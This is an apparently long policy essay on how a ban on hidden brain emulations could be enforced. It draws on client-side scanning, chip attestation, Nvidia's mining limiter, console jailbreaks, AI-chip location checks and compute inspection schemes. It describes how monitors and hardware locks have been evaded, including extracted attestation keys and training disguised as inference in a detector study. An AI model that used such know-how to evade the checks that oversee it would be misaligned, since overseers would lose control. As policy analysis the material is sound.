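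More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to abandon its plan to scan customers' photos on their own devices. Apple postponed the launch in September 2021 and dropped the system in December 2022, the same day it announced stronger encryption for iCloud photos. It later said that scanning private files would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands to search for other things. The system never ran on customers' photos, so no detection rate exists. It would have missed anyone who turned off iCloud photo storage, which Apple allowed.

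### Objections, replies and the European proposal

Two months after Apple's announcement, *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) set out the case against client-side scanning. The 14 computer scientists who wrote it included several inventors of modern cryptography. One of their objections is that a scanner on every phone searches the private files of people whom nobody suspects, whereas police use a wiretap to listen to a suspect.

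Another problem is that the same scanner will look for whatever its operators put on the list, and users can't check what the hashes stand for. A government could add political material, which Green Dam's filters included. The scanner also gives criminals and foreign spies another program to attack, so Abelson and colleagues reject the argument that scanning is safer because it happens on the device. They think that scanning would help the police little despite these risks, since offenders have many ways to avoid detection.

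Supporters reply that the scanner doesn't have to reveal anything about innocent files. According to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, holds that matching known images works, is already in use and respects privacy. In 2022 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence, wrote that they had found no reason client-side scanning couldn't be safe in many situations. Apple's rule about organizations in two countries partly addressed the worry about secret additions to the list. Such safeguards would make abuse harder, but a government that can require scanning can probably change the safeguards too.

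Supporters also argue that without scanning on devices, serious harm can go undetected. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, so a company can't scan messages on its servers. If the devices don't scan them either, abuse images can circulate unseen. Similarly, without monitoring on people's own machines, emulations could be held prisoner there and never found.

The European Union has argued about this since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order companies to scan messages, including encrypted ones. The member states' position of November 2025 dropped the explicit duty to scan all private messages, according to a report quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). Under a temporary law that the EU renewed in July 2026, companies may scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until 3 April 2028.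 Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo do so.

Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law as well. But Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that Ireland, which is chairing the talks for the member states, has proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. Breyer (2026), a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have also signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

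Other parts of the law are also disputed. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants searches limited to known images and particular suspects, with a judge's approval, as Rudl (2026) describes in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*. The two sides aim to finish on 8 December 2026, but Reuter considers this far from certain.

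Hardly anyone defends the images this law targets, yet after more than four years its supporters have not made scanning of private devices mandatory. A proposal to scan for emulations would probably face at least as much opposition, unless the public came to care about emulations as much as it does about children.

### A billion machines

Suppose a government got its monitor anyway, with the 99% detection rate and 0.1% false alarm rate from the earlier example. Among a billion computers, the monitor would flag 990 of the 1,000 violators and about a million innocent owners. At an hour per flag, 500 officers would need a year to check them all.

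Suppose a second check on the flagged computers had the same error rates as the first monitor, and its errors were independent. It would clear all but about 1,000 of the innocent machines and miss only ten of the violators.

| Independent checks passed | Violators still flagged | Innocent machines still flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 999,999 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 980 | 1,000 | 49.5% |
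| 3 | 970 | 1 | 99.9% |

After *k* checks, the earlier formula for the share of correct flags becomes *d*^*k* *p* / (*d*^*k* *p* + *f*^*k* (1 − *p*)), where *p* is again the share of computers that break the rule. Because the false alarm rate *f* is much smaller than the detection rate *d*, each extra check removes far more of the computers that follow the rule than of those that break it.

The improvement shrinks quickly if both checks make the same mistakes, as they might with a legitimate brain simulation. If the second check also flagged half of the machines that the first had wrongly flagged, about 500,000 innocent owners would remain under suspicion, and only one flag in 500 would be correct.

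The example also overstates how well the monitor would work, because it assumes that violators leave it running. If nine in ten of them disabled it, the first check would still flag about a million innocent people but only 99 violators. Repeated scans also add false alarms. With daily scans, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per scan and independent errors, the monitor would flag about 31% of innocent computers at least once in a year, or more than 300 million.

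Apple's threshold of 30 matches was meant to reduce false alarms, as repeated checks do, but a hidden emulation might have only one file to match. A second monitor on the same computer would be a poor substitute for more matches, because an owner who can disable one monitor can probably disable both. Evidence from outside the computer, such as its electricity use or a witness's report, is more likely to be independent.

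## Building the rule into the hardware

An owner can delete a monitoring program in minutes, but removing a feature from a finished processor is nearly impossible. A government could therefore make chip makers build the rule into emulation hardware, so that a machine either refuses to run an unlicensed emulation or reports it. Companies have already built rules into telephones, graphics cards, data-centre processors and game consoles, and the consoles have the best record.

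### How a chip refuses or reports

Enforcement in hardware starts at the factory, where the maker seals a different private key into each chip. The chip can sign messages with the key but never outputs it. The maker also certifies a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

The chip then records what the computer runs as it starts, in a process engineers call a measured start-up. Each program in the start-up sequence calculates the next program's hash before handing over control, and the chip mixes that hash into a stored number. If the stored number is *r* and the hash function is *h*, the new number is *h*(*r*, *h*(next program)). Each value depends on the one before, so altering any program, or the order in which they start, changes the final number.

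Remote attestation is a signed statement from the chip to a distant party about which software the machine is running. A regulator's server might send the chip a random number. The chip signs that number together with its start-up record, and the server checks the signature and compares the record with a list of approved software. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't reuse an old answer from when the machine was running approved software.

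A chip can also block unapproved software. Before running a program, its start-up code checks that an approved organization has signed it, and stops if none has. iPhones and game consoles work this way.

With either method, the chip only compares programs with an approved list, so it doesn't need to recognize an emulation. The drawback is the same as with the Linux checker described earlier: the chip also blocks harmless programs that nobody has approved. An approved emulation program could still load a stolen scan, unless the chip checked data files as well. Attestation achieves little unless somebody demands it. Windows 11 officially requires a chip capable of attestation, and some online games block players whose machines fail the check, but someone running an emulation offline doesn't have to pass a server's check, so on private machines the chip itself would have to block unapproved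 programs.

All of this requires a lot of trust. The chip's designer could add a backdoor, the factory could keep copies of the keys, and developers of approved software could leave a flaw that lets other programs run. Whoever holds the signing keys decides what every machine may run, and a government could press them to block a newspaper's software along with the emulations. The rule also depends on owners being unable to extract the keys from their own chips. Someone with an extracted key can sign false reports until the maker finds out and cancels the key.

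### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government proposed a chip that would give people strong encryption and still let the police listen to their calls. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how the chip, called Clipper, worked. Each conversation had its own key. The sender's chip encrypted a copy of that key with a second key, unique to the chip, and sent it in an extra block of data. The receiving chip would not decrypt the conversation until it had received this block. Under this arrangement, known as key escrow, two government agencies each held a share of the second key. Police with a wiretap could ask for both shares, combine them and decrypt the call.

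AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the system. In 1992 it had announced a telephone encryption device that used ordinary encryption. The government worried that criminals would buy it and persuaded the company to switch to Clipper. As an incentive, the government agreed to buy a significant number of the devices, which sold for over $1,000 each.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the chip's strong encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that the technology had met its basic design objective and that nobody had to use it.

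Blaze thinks the plan would have failed even without the flaw. Each programmed chip cost about $30, according to The Register, while software could increasingly do the same job on a computer the buyer already owned. The database of keys would have been an attractive target for spies, and criminals had little reason to choose a product the government had announced it could unlock. By 1996 Clipper was effectively dead. The government tried several variants, then gave up on key escrow by the end of the decade.

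Police managed without built-in access to encrypted messages. In 2010 they encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases and recovered the evidence in all six. According to Blaze, this is because a readable copy of a message, or the key to it, usually exists on some computer that investigators can reach. But police with a wiretap already know whom they suspect, and an enforcer searching for hidden emulations would not.

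Because Clipper was voluntary, its failure is only weak evidence that a compulsory chip would fail. A government could solve the shortage of buyers by banning every alternative. For encryption, that would have meant banning programs like PGP, which were already spreading freely, and for emulations, it would mean banning the sale of ordinary processors.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In 2021 Nvidia tried to slow down one kind of computation on consumer graphics cards, a task much closer to detecting emulations. The target was mining for Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose miners earned coins by racing to solve numerical puzzles. Graphics cards do thousands of simple calculations at once, which suits mining as well as games. Cards were scarce, and miners were competing with gamers for them.

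*GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the driver software for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 graphics card would detect features of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about half. Miners could buy a separate range of cards that didn't do graphics.

The cards accepted only drivers that Nvidia had signed. About three weeks after the launch, Nvidia itself released a signed driver for developers with part of the limiter missing. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) points out that Nvidia could withdraw the driver from its own site but couldn't stop people from sharing it, and that the cards would go on accepting it because the signature was genuine. Some of the limiter's checks still worked, but the failure was embarrassing because, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto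 Performance on RTX 3060* mentions, there had been earlier claims that several levels of security would make the limiter unhackable.

Nvidia restored the limiter with a later driver, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, and from late May 2021 added it to newly made cards of three faster models. Over the following year, outside programmers got mining back to about 70% of full speed. On 7 May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that it could fully unlock some of the cards, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022).

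*Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* (Tom's Hardware) found that the new software raised the speed of one card from 77 million puzzle attempts a second to about 109 million. The software worked on almost every limited model. The two exceptions had a newer version of the limiter, and within weeks NiceHash had them running at 90% of full speed, according to *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (Tom's Hardware).

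Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, and Nvidia dropped the limiter about a month later. So the limiter slowed most miners for about a year, a large part of the time that it mattered. That was a partial success, like Denuvo's twelve weeks. It is hard to say whether gamers got more cards as a result, because mining also became less profitable for other reasons. Such a limiter would hinder the owner of a hidden emulation less, because someone who can afford twice as many cards can make up for a 50% slowdown.

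### Why workloads are hard to recognize

A graphics chip receives instructions to multiply, add and move numbers, with no label for what the numbers represent. The multiplications in an emulation could look much like those in a weather forecast or a language model. Wuebbling acknowledges in the announcement that Nvidia's chips are programmable and that users are "constantly discovering new applications for them".

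Ethereum was an unusually easy target in one respect, because its algorithm was public and miners couldn't change it without the network rejecting their answers. Even so, PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) notes that the limiter didn't slow the mining of some other currencies. The owner of an emulation doesn't need a network to accept the results, so they can rewrite the program freely.

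Researchers have since had better results with broader categories of work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) found that readings that Nvidia's chips already provide were enough to recognize AI training, without access to the model or its data. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) used a probe to record the electric current. A program sorted the recordings into AI training, ordinary use of AI models and other computing, and was right 97% of the time on models it hadn't encountered. Gargiulo also tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use, and a strengthened version of the detector caught at least 99% of the training in three of them.

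These are good results, and a chip maker could probably build something similar into its products. But both detectors learned from many examples of AI training, and nobody can collect examples of human emulations until some exist.

### Twelve years for the Xbox One

Game consoles have a much better record because they run only programs their makers have signed, so the makers don't have to recognize forbidden ones.

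| Console | Launch | First public break | Time until the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | Late 2015, on older system software | About 2 years |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026, original model only | Over 12 years |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 13 months |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | October 2022 on older system software, September 2026 on nearly all versions | About 2 years, then nearly 6 |
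| Xbox Series X and S | November 2020 | No full break known by March 2026 | More than 5 years |

At a conference in March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated what TechSpot calls the first public, reproducible breach of the Xbox One's hardware defences. In 2024 a hobbyist had gained limited control of part of the system software, but not enough to run pirated games. Microsoft can't repair the flaw Gaasedelen used in existing machines, but TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* judges the attack too complex for widespread use. 3DTested reports that nobody had hacked the console's successors.

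Pure Xbox (2026) mentions a 2019 talk in which the Microsoft engineer Tony Chen explained how the team had secured the console. The team assumed that the attacker would be the console's owner, who would have physical access and plenty of time. Microsoft also let owners run their own programs in a separate developer mode, so hobbyists had less reason to attack the rest of the system.

Sony has had a harder year. Antipov (2026), in *PS5 взломали почти до самой свежей прошивки*, reports that a jailbreak published in September works on PlayStation 5 system software from version 7.00 to 13.60, and on the newer PS5 Pro. The jailbreak also runs the latest games (TechSpot, *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version*, 2026). Sony's next version was apparently broken in less than three weeks, although hackers couldn't yet extract protected game files from it (Antipov, *PS5 снова взломали.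 Последняя прошивка продержалась меньше трёх недель*, 2026). Campbell (2026), in *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked*, is more cautious because the evidence was a video. By early December Sony was releasing another security update, days after a hacker had hinted at a new jailbreak (GamesRadar+, *New PS5 system update arrives days after hacker teases new jailbreak*).

The Xbox One is the best evidence that a chip can enforce a rule against its owner for a long time. Its lock held for twelve years, which is longer than most computers stay useful, so a lock that good on emulation hardware might hold until the hardware was old and slow. But it would probably face stronger attackers, because breaking it could give them a skilled worker they never have to pay, which is worth more than the free games a pirate gets by breaking a console.

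A console also only has to play games. Scientists, students and companies run new programs of their own every day, and no authority could sign them all. Extending the Xbox's protection to emulation hardware would mean restricting every powerful computer to signed programs.

### When the attacker owns the machine

Data centres already use chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia that can shield a program from everyone else, including the data centre's operator. A process called remote attestation lets a distant customer check that the right program is running. A hospital can use such chips to process patient records on a rented machine. In principle, an emulation could use them for protection against its host. Before agreeing to run, it could demand attestation that the host's software logs every pause and copy.

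In the autumn of 2025, three studies showed how weak this protection can be against someone with physical access to the machine. Battering RAM, by a team that included researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, defeated the defences of Intel and AMD server processors with about $50 of equipment. WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted an Intel processor's attestation key with equipment costing less than $1,000. Some of the WireTap researchers then published TEE.fail, which extracted keys from newer, fully updated machines for a similar price and also undermined the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. An attacker with such a key can produce attestation reports that look genuine.

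Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to protect against physical attacks of this kind. That is reasonable for a data centre, where guards and cameras keep strangers away from the machines. But it means the makers do not guarantee protection against someone who runs a stolen scan at home, since that person owns the computer and can work on it for months with nobody watching.

The Xbox One suggests that chip makers could do better if they designed chips from the start to resist attacks by their owners, though the chips would be more expensive and probably slower. For now, attestation looks more useful for licensed hosts, because a regulator could seal the room and inspect the machines for tampering. An individual attack also takes skill, and a maker can cancel a stolen key once it knows about the theft. Those limits would help little if one skilled person sold keys to everyone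 else.

### Location checks on AI chips

The most advanced plans for building rules into hardware today concern AI chips. US lawmakers want to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China, and many proposals would have each chip help determine its own location.

One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the reply, which the chip signs with a key stored inside it. A signal can't travel faster than *c*, about 300,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply takes *t* seconds, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away. A reply within ten milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The method fails if someone extracts the key, since they could then sign replies from any computer.

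The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a security mechanism for advanced chips sold abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the government up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and let the Commerce Department choose the mechanism. The choices include location signals, statements by the company and periodic inspections, so the final rule might not involve the chip itself.

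The Chip Security Act could become law soon. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The negotiated text includes the Chip Security Act, according to *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that a senior House Republican released this text on 8 December and that a vote could follow within days.

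Supporters and opponents disagree about whether the technology works. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

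They also disagree about how the rule would affect sales. Three companies that develop location technology told congressional leaders that better verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales. The companies acknowledged that they would profit too, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Opponents fear that foreign customers will avoid chips subject to US government oversight. China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking features, which the company denied building. A few days later, Nvidia published a statement against back doors and "kill switches" in chips, citing Clipper as an example of how such plans go wrong.

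Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, supports the bill's aim but thinks the bill is too weak. Periodic inspections could be predictable, and some of the deadlines may come too late given Rehman's forecast of AI progress.

A location check would be of limited use in a law on emulations. It could show a regulator which buildings contain powerful chips, but not what the chips are running. The American bill is also aimed at exports, so it would not cover a computer bought and used in the United States.

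In 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues described a more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would cover the computation as well. Each AI chip would have a second processor to monitor its work and enforce rules on it, and a sealed enclosure would protect both from tampering. Anyone could examine the design, and authorized parties could update the rules, so that two rival states could enforce a treaty on each other's chips without revealing what they were working on.

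This design would suit licensed emulation hosts. The second processor could count running copies or limit how fast they run. But the design is still at the research stage and would need an enclosure that could withstand tampering by a government that has the chip. It would also give great power to whoever controls the updates. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, argue that interventions further up the supply chain tend to be blunter, and a rule in the chip would apply to every customer because of what a few might do.

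### Chips already sold

New rules rarely reach old hardware. When Nvidia extended its limiter in 2021, Wuebbling stated in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the extension would apply only to newly made cards. Nintendo fixed the Switch's flaw in later consoles, but it couldn't repair the more than 14 million it had already sold.

Suppose chip makers sell the same number of chips every year, each chip lasts ten years, and from a certain date all new chips enforce the rule. Five years later, half of the working chips still won't enforce it. Someone planning to break the law could use one of these older chips, which would probably sell at a premium. Even if only 1% of a billion computers escaped the rule, that would be ten million machines.

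Old chips become less dangerous as new ones improve. If computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, a ten-year-old chip does a sixteenth of the work of a new one that sold for the same price. Someone who needed 100 new chips to run an emulation at normal speed would need 1,600 old ones, and the electricity to power them. With only 100 old chips, the emulation would run at a sixteenth of normal speed, which might not bother someone who cared more about holding it captive than about getting work from it.

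The rule would therefore have to be built into chips well before the first human emulation. If hardware is already cheap by then, as it was in many of Sandberg's simulations, a government would have to put locks on general-purpose computers decades beforehand, when everyone affected would be using them for something else.

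## Measuring from outside: electricity, chips and network traffic

A computer with no monitoring program and no lock in its chip still uses electricity, nearly all of which it gives off as heat, and someone had to buy the hardware. If the computer is online, its internet provider can see how much data it sends, when, and to which addresses, even when encryption hides the contents. Obfuscating a program or running it on encrypted data doesn't reduce the electricity it uses, and usually increases it.

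Electricity use, chip purchases and network traffic mostly show how large an activity is. A megawatt used to emulate brains produces as much heat as one used to forecast the weather, and the invoices for the processors could be identical. Measurements taken close to the machine can reveal the type of work. Gargiulo's current probe, for example, could distinguish AI training from other computing, but somebody had to attach it to the machine, whereas a meter outside a building measures only the total power used inside.

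Network traffic is probably the least useful signal, because a working emulation needs little bandwidth and a captive one needs none. The exception is when the model itself is downloaded. A typical household downloads less than a terabyte a month, so a compact human model of 1,000 terabytes would equal more than 80 years of its downloads. An internet provider would almost certainly notice a transfer of that size to a private address, but it couldn't detect a model delivered on disks.

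### How big an emulation would be

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing needs of an emulation in a roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Their estimates depend on how much biological detail the program has to include. The table converts four of them into numbers of chips like Nvidia's H100, a 2022 accelerator (a processor that does many simple calculations at once). An H100 does about 10^15 operations a second and draws up to 700 watts.

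| What the program keeps track of | Operations per second | Accelerators | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1 | 700 watts |
| Each neuron and connection | 10^18 | 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts |
| Voltages along each neuron's branches | 10^22 | 10 million | 7 gigawatts |
| Chemicals inside each neuron | 10^25 | 10 billion | 7,000 gigawatts |

The roadmap estimates that the most detailed emulation, which follows single molecules, would need 10^43 operations a second. At the other extreme, a program that handles neurons only in groups would probably not reproduce a particular person. The usual working figure of 10^18 is rough, because the roadmap lists 10^15 connections, ten operations for each and a thousand time steps a second, which multiply to 10^19.

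At 10^18 operations per second, an emulation running at normal speed would need 1,000 accelerators and 0.7 megawatts, not counting cooling. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* gives an efficiency for the H100 that implies the same power. *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, equates a gigawatt with roughly a million American homes, so one emulation would use as much electricity as about 700 homes. A large American house typically has a supply of 48 kilowatts at most, about a fifteenth of what the emulation would need.

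Chinese researchers have run a simplified network of this size, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion connections, on 14,012 graphics chips (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, 2022). The network ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. It wasn't an emulation, because nobody has mapped the individual connections of a human brain. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) gives the cluster's peak speed as 1.26 × 10^17 operations a second. If speed rose in proportion to hardware, running the network in real time would take a cluster with a peak speed of 8 × 10^18 to 1.5 × 10^19 operations a second. That is close to what the roadmap's inputs imply, though better software could reduce the requirement.

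Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reached a much lower figure after consulting more than 30 experts. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second are enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10^21. But this estimate is for any program that can do what people do, and a program that has to reproduce one person's brain may need far more. If 10^15 were enough for an emulation, a single accelerator could already run one, and electricity use would not help an enforcer find it.

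An emulation's memory needs could make it easier to notice than its calculations do. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap estimates that the 10^18 version needs 8,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so holding all of this would take 100,000 of them, a hundred times as many as the calculations need. Slower, cheaper memory could hold some of it, but the emulation would then spend much of its time waiting for data. In the Chinese run, too, memory largely determined how many neurons fitted on each chip.

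Running the emulation more slowly makes it easier to hide. At a hundredth of normal speed, the calculations would need only ten accelerators and 7 kilowatts, about as much power as a home electric car charger uses. As with old chips, a captor might accept the delay, although each day of the emulated person's life would take more than three months to run.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China has tried to enforce a ban on Bitcoin mining, a computation that uses a great deal of electricity. Bitcoin miners compete to solve numerical puzzles, as Ethereum miners did, but they use specialized chips. The hashrate, the number of guesses miners make per second, measures how much mining is going on. Anyone can estimate the worldwide hashrate from how quickly miners solve the puzzles. One exahash is 10^18 guesses.

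China was once the centre of cryptocurrency mining. Fortune (2021) reported Cambridge University figures for China's share of world mining and an estimate by the consultancy Rystad that mining had used about 1.1% of the country's electricity in 2020. Provinces such as Sichuan closed mines in the first half of 2021, and a blanket ban followed in September, according to Forkast (2022).

| Date | China's reported share of world mining |
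|---|---|
| September 2019 | Over 75% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% |
| April 2026 | 12.0% |

The figures up to January 2022 come from Cambridge, and the last two come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by the mining company Luxor. The two series may not be exactly comparable.

The crackdown stopped a very large number of mining machines. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that the worldwide hashrate dropped to 57 exahashes a second on 27 June 2021, then climbed to 194 by 21 December, almost the level before the ban. Miners can't change this total by misreporting where they are, so the drop must mean that machines stopped.

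The reported zero is much less believable. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance located miners by the network addresses recorded by mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their work and share the proceeds. An address shows where a connection appears to come from, which may not be where the machine is. This method placed 3.1% of world mining in Germany and 2.0% in Ireland, although the Centre knew of no significant mining in either country.

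The sudden recovery in September is also suspicious. To go from nothing to 30 exahashes in a month, miners would have had to find or build a huge number of hidden sites. The Centre thinks it more likely that many miners never stopped, but made themselves appear to be abroad until they felt safe showing Chinese addresses again. It judges that such disguises usually affect its method only moderately, but the ban suddenly gave miners a strong reason to use them. During the two months when the data were least accurate, an enforcer relying on network addresses would have thought the ban a complete success.

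Mining in China has continued. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) put the country third in the world, with about 145 exahashes a second. Philpot (2026), in *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, gives about 120 for April 2026, after enforcement in Xinjiang in December 2025 took about 13% of Chinese capacity offline. The April figure is still four times what Cambridge found in September 2021, because the whole industry has grown.

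Philpot also reports that the machines now in use consume about 14 to 25 joules per trillion guesses. At those rates, 120 exahashes a second would draw 1.7 to 3 gigawatts, enough to run 2,400 to 4,300 emulations at 0.7 megawatts each. Miners would be drawing that much power nearly five years after the ban, in a country where state companies run the electricity grid.

The authorities may still be able to find the mines. A power company would probably notice a customer using several megawatts, and the closures in Xinjiang suggest that the government can shut large sites when it decides to. Some officials may not have looked very hard. The ban also cut China's share of the industry from nearly half to about an eighth, partly because miners moved their machines abroad and kept running them there. A national ban on private emulations could easily have the same result.

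An enforcer would know less about how well a ban on emulations was working than a ban on Bitcoin mining. Bitcoin's total mining is public, so everyone can see a large drop, but nobody would publish a worldwide total of emulations.

### Mining on stolen computers

Electricity use can also lead investigators to the wrong person. In cryptojacking, criminals mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, and the victims pay for the power. Sergio Pastrana and Guillermo Suarez-Tangil examined 1.2 million malicious mining programs in 2019 and linked more than 4.4% of Monero, a cryptocurrency that ordinary processors can mine, to cryptojacking.

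Criminals often hijack rented machines because they are powerful and always on. In 2021 Google looked at 50 recently hijacked accounts on its cloud service and found that criminals had used 86% of them to mine cryptocurrency. The security company Sysdig estimated in 2022 that one group had made about $8,100 from mining while running up $430,000 in cloud bills for its victims.

Victims of cryptojacking are likely to notice a bill that large and have good reason to find and remove the program, so an enforcer can expect their help. But someone who keeps an emulation on their own computer would pay the bill without complaint. Small thefts of computing power are the most likely to go undetected, because the victim notices only a noisier fan or a slightly slower machine.

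Eckersley and Sandberg's worry about stolen computing time therefore depends on how many machines one emulation needs. The parts of a simulated brain have to exchange signals constantly. The computers in *Digital Twin Brain* did this every simulated millisecond, over links of 200 gigabits a second. A thousand hijacked home computers on ordinary internet connections would be far too slow, so for now a thief would need a large part of a data centre, whose operator would see 0.7 megawatts of unexplained use. If one processor could run an emulation, a thief with a thousand hijacked computers could hold a thousand people, and each computer's owner would see only a small increase in their electricity bill.

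### Heat from a house

The law may bar an enforcer from taking measurements that are physically possible. In January 1992, US federal agents parked near Danny Lee Kyllo's home in Oregon and pointed a thermal camera at it. Part of the roof and one wall were hotter than the rest of the building and much warmer than the neighbouring homes. The agents concluded that Kyllo was growing cannabis under lamps. They used the thermal images, tips from informants and electricity bills to get a search warrant, and found more than 100 plants.

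In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that using the camera was itself a search, so the agents should have had a warrant. The ruling applies when the government uses a device "not in general public use" to learn details of a home that it could otherwise have learned only by going inside. The dissenting justices thought the agents had only observed heat that had already left the house.

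*Kyllo* would prevent American police from driving down every street with thermal cameras to look for emulations, but they could still use a camera on one house if they already had enough evidence to persuade a judge. The ruling may weaken with time. Thermal cameras that plug into a phone now cost a few hundred dollars, so a court might decide that they are now in general public use.

Electricity records are easier to obtain, because the power company already has them. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled on smart meters in Naperville, Illinois, that recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes. It held that collecting the readings was a search but a reasonable one, partly because the city wanted them to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone. A programme that used such readings to find illegal emulations would have a weaker case for being reasonable.

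Even with complete access to the records, the police would have to rule out many innocent explanations. A household that draws an extra 7 kilowatts day and night may have ten accelerators in the cellar, but it may also have a heated pool or a legal cryptocurrency-mining business. The police could use the readings to choose which houses to investigate further, but they would then need a warrant or a witness to learn more.

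### Counting AI chips

Researchers on AI treaties have the most detailed plans for policing computation through its hardware. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gave the first full proposal. It would let a government or international body check the large training runs that produce advanced AI models, in three steps:

1. Governments track specialized AI chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors know who owns each one.
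2. At random moments, about once every ten days, each chip records a fingerprint of the model in its memory. The owner keeps a record of the whole training run.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips for fingerprints and signs of tampering. They then check that the owner's records would really have produced those fingerprints, and that the run followed the rules.

Sampling works because a big training run uses many chips and inspectors need to find only one of them. If a share *x* of all chips takes part, and each of them has a chance *y* of having saved a fingerprint, the chance of catching the run in *n* inspections is 1 − (1 − *xy*)^*n*. Shavit imagines ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end, inspectors would need to make about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector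 checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Suppose the same scheme could recognize an emulation from a fingerprint, and one was running on 1,000 of the ten million chips. With *y* at 95%, roughly 300 inspectors would need to examine about 24,000 chips a month for a 90% chance of finding it. If the emulation needed only one chip, about 115,000 inspectors would have to examine nearly 9.5 million chips a month. A less intrusive method would then have little advantage, because they would be examining almost every chip.

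Shavit deliberately leaves out home computers. Enforcing rules on them through hardware would mean policing how individuals use their own machines, which Shavit calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Shavit also concedes that once somebody has trained a forbidden model, others could copy it undetectably and run it on consumer graphics cards. The same would be true of an emulation built from a leaked scan.

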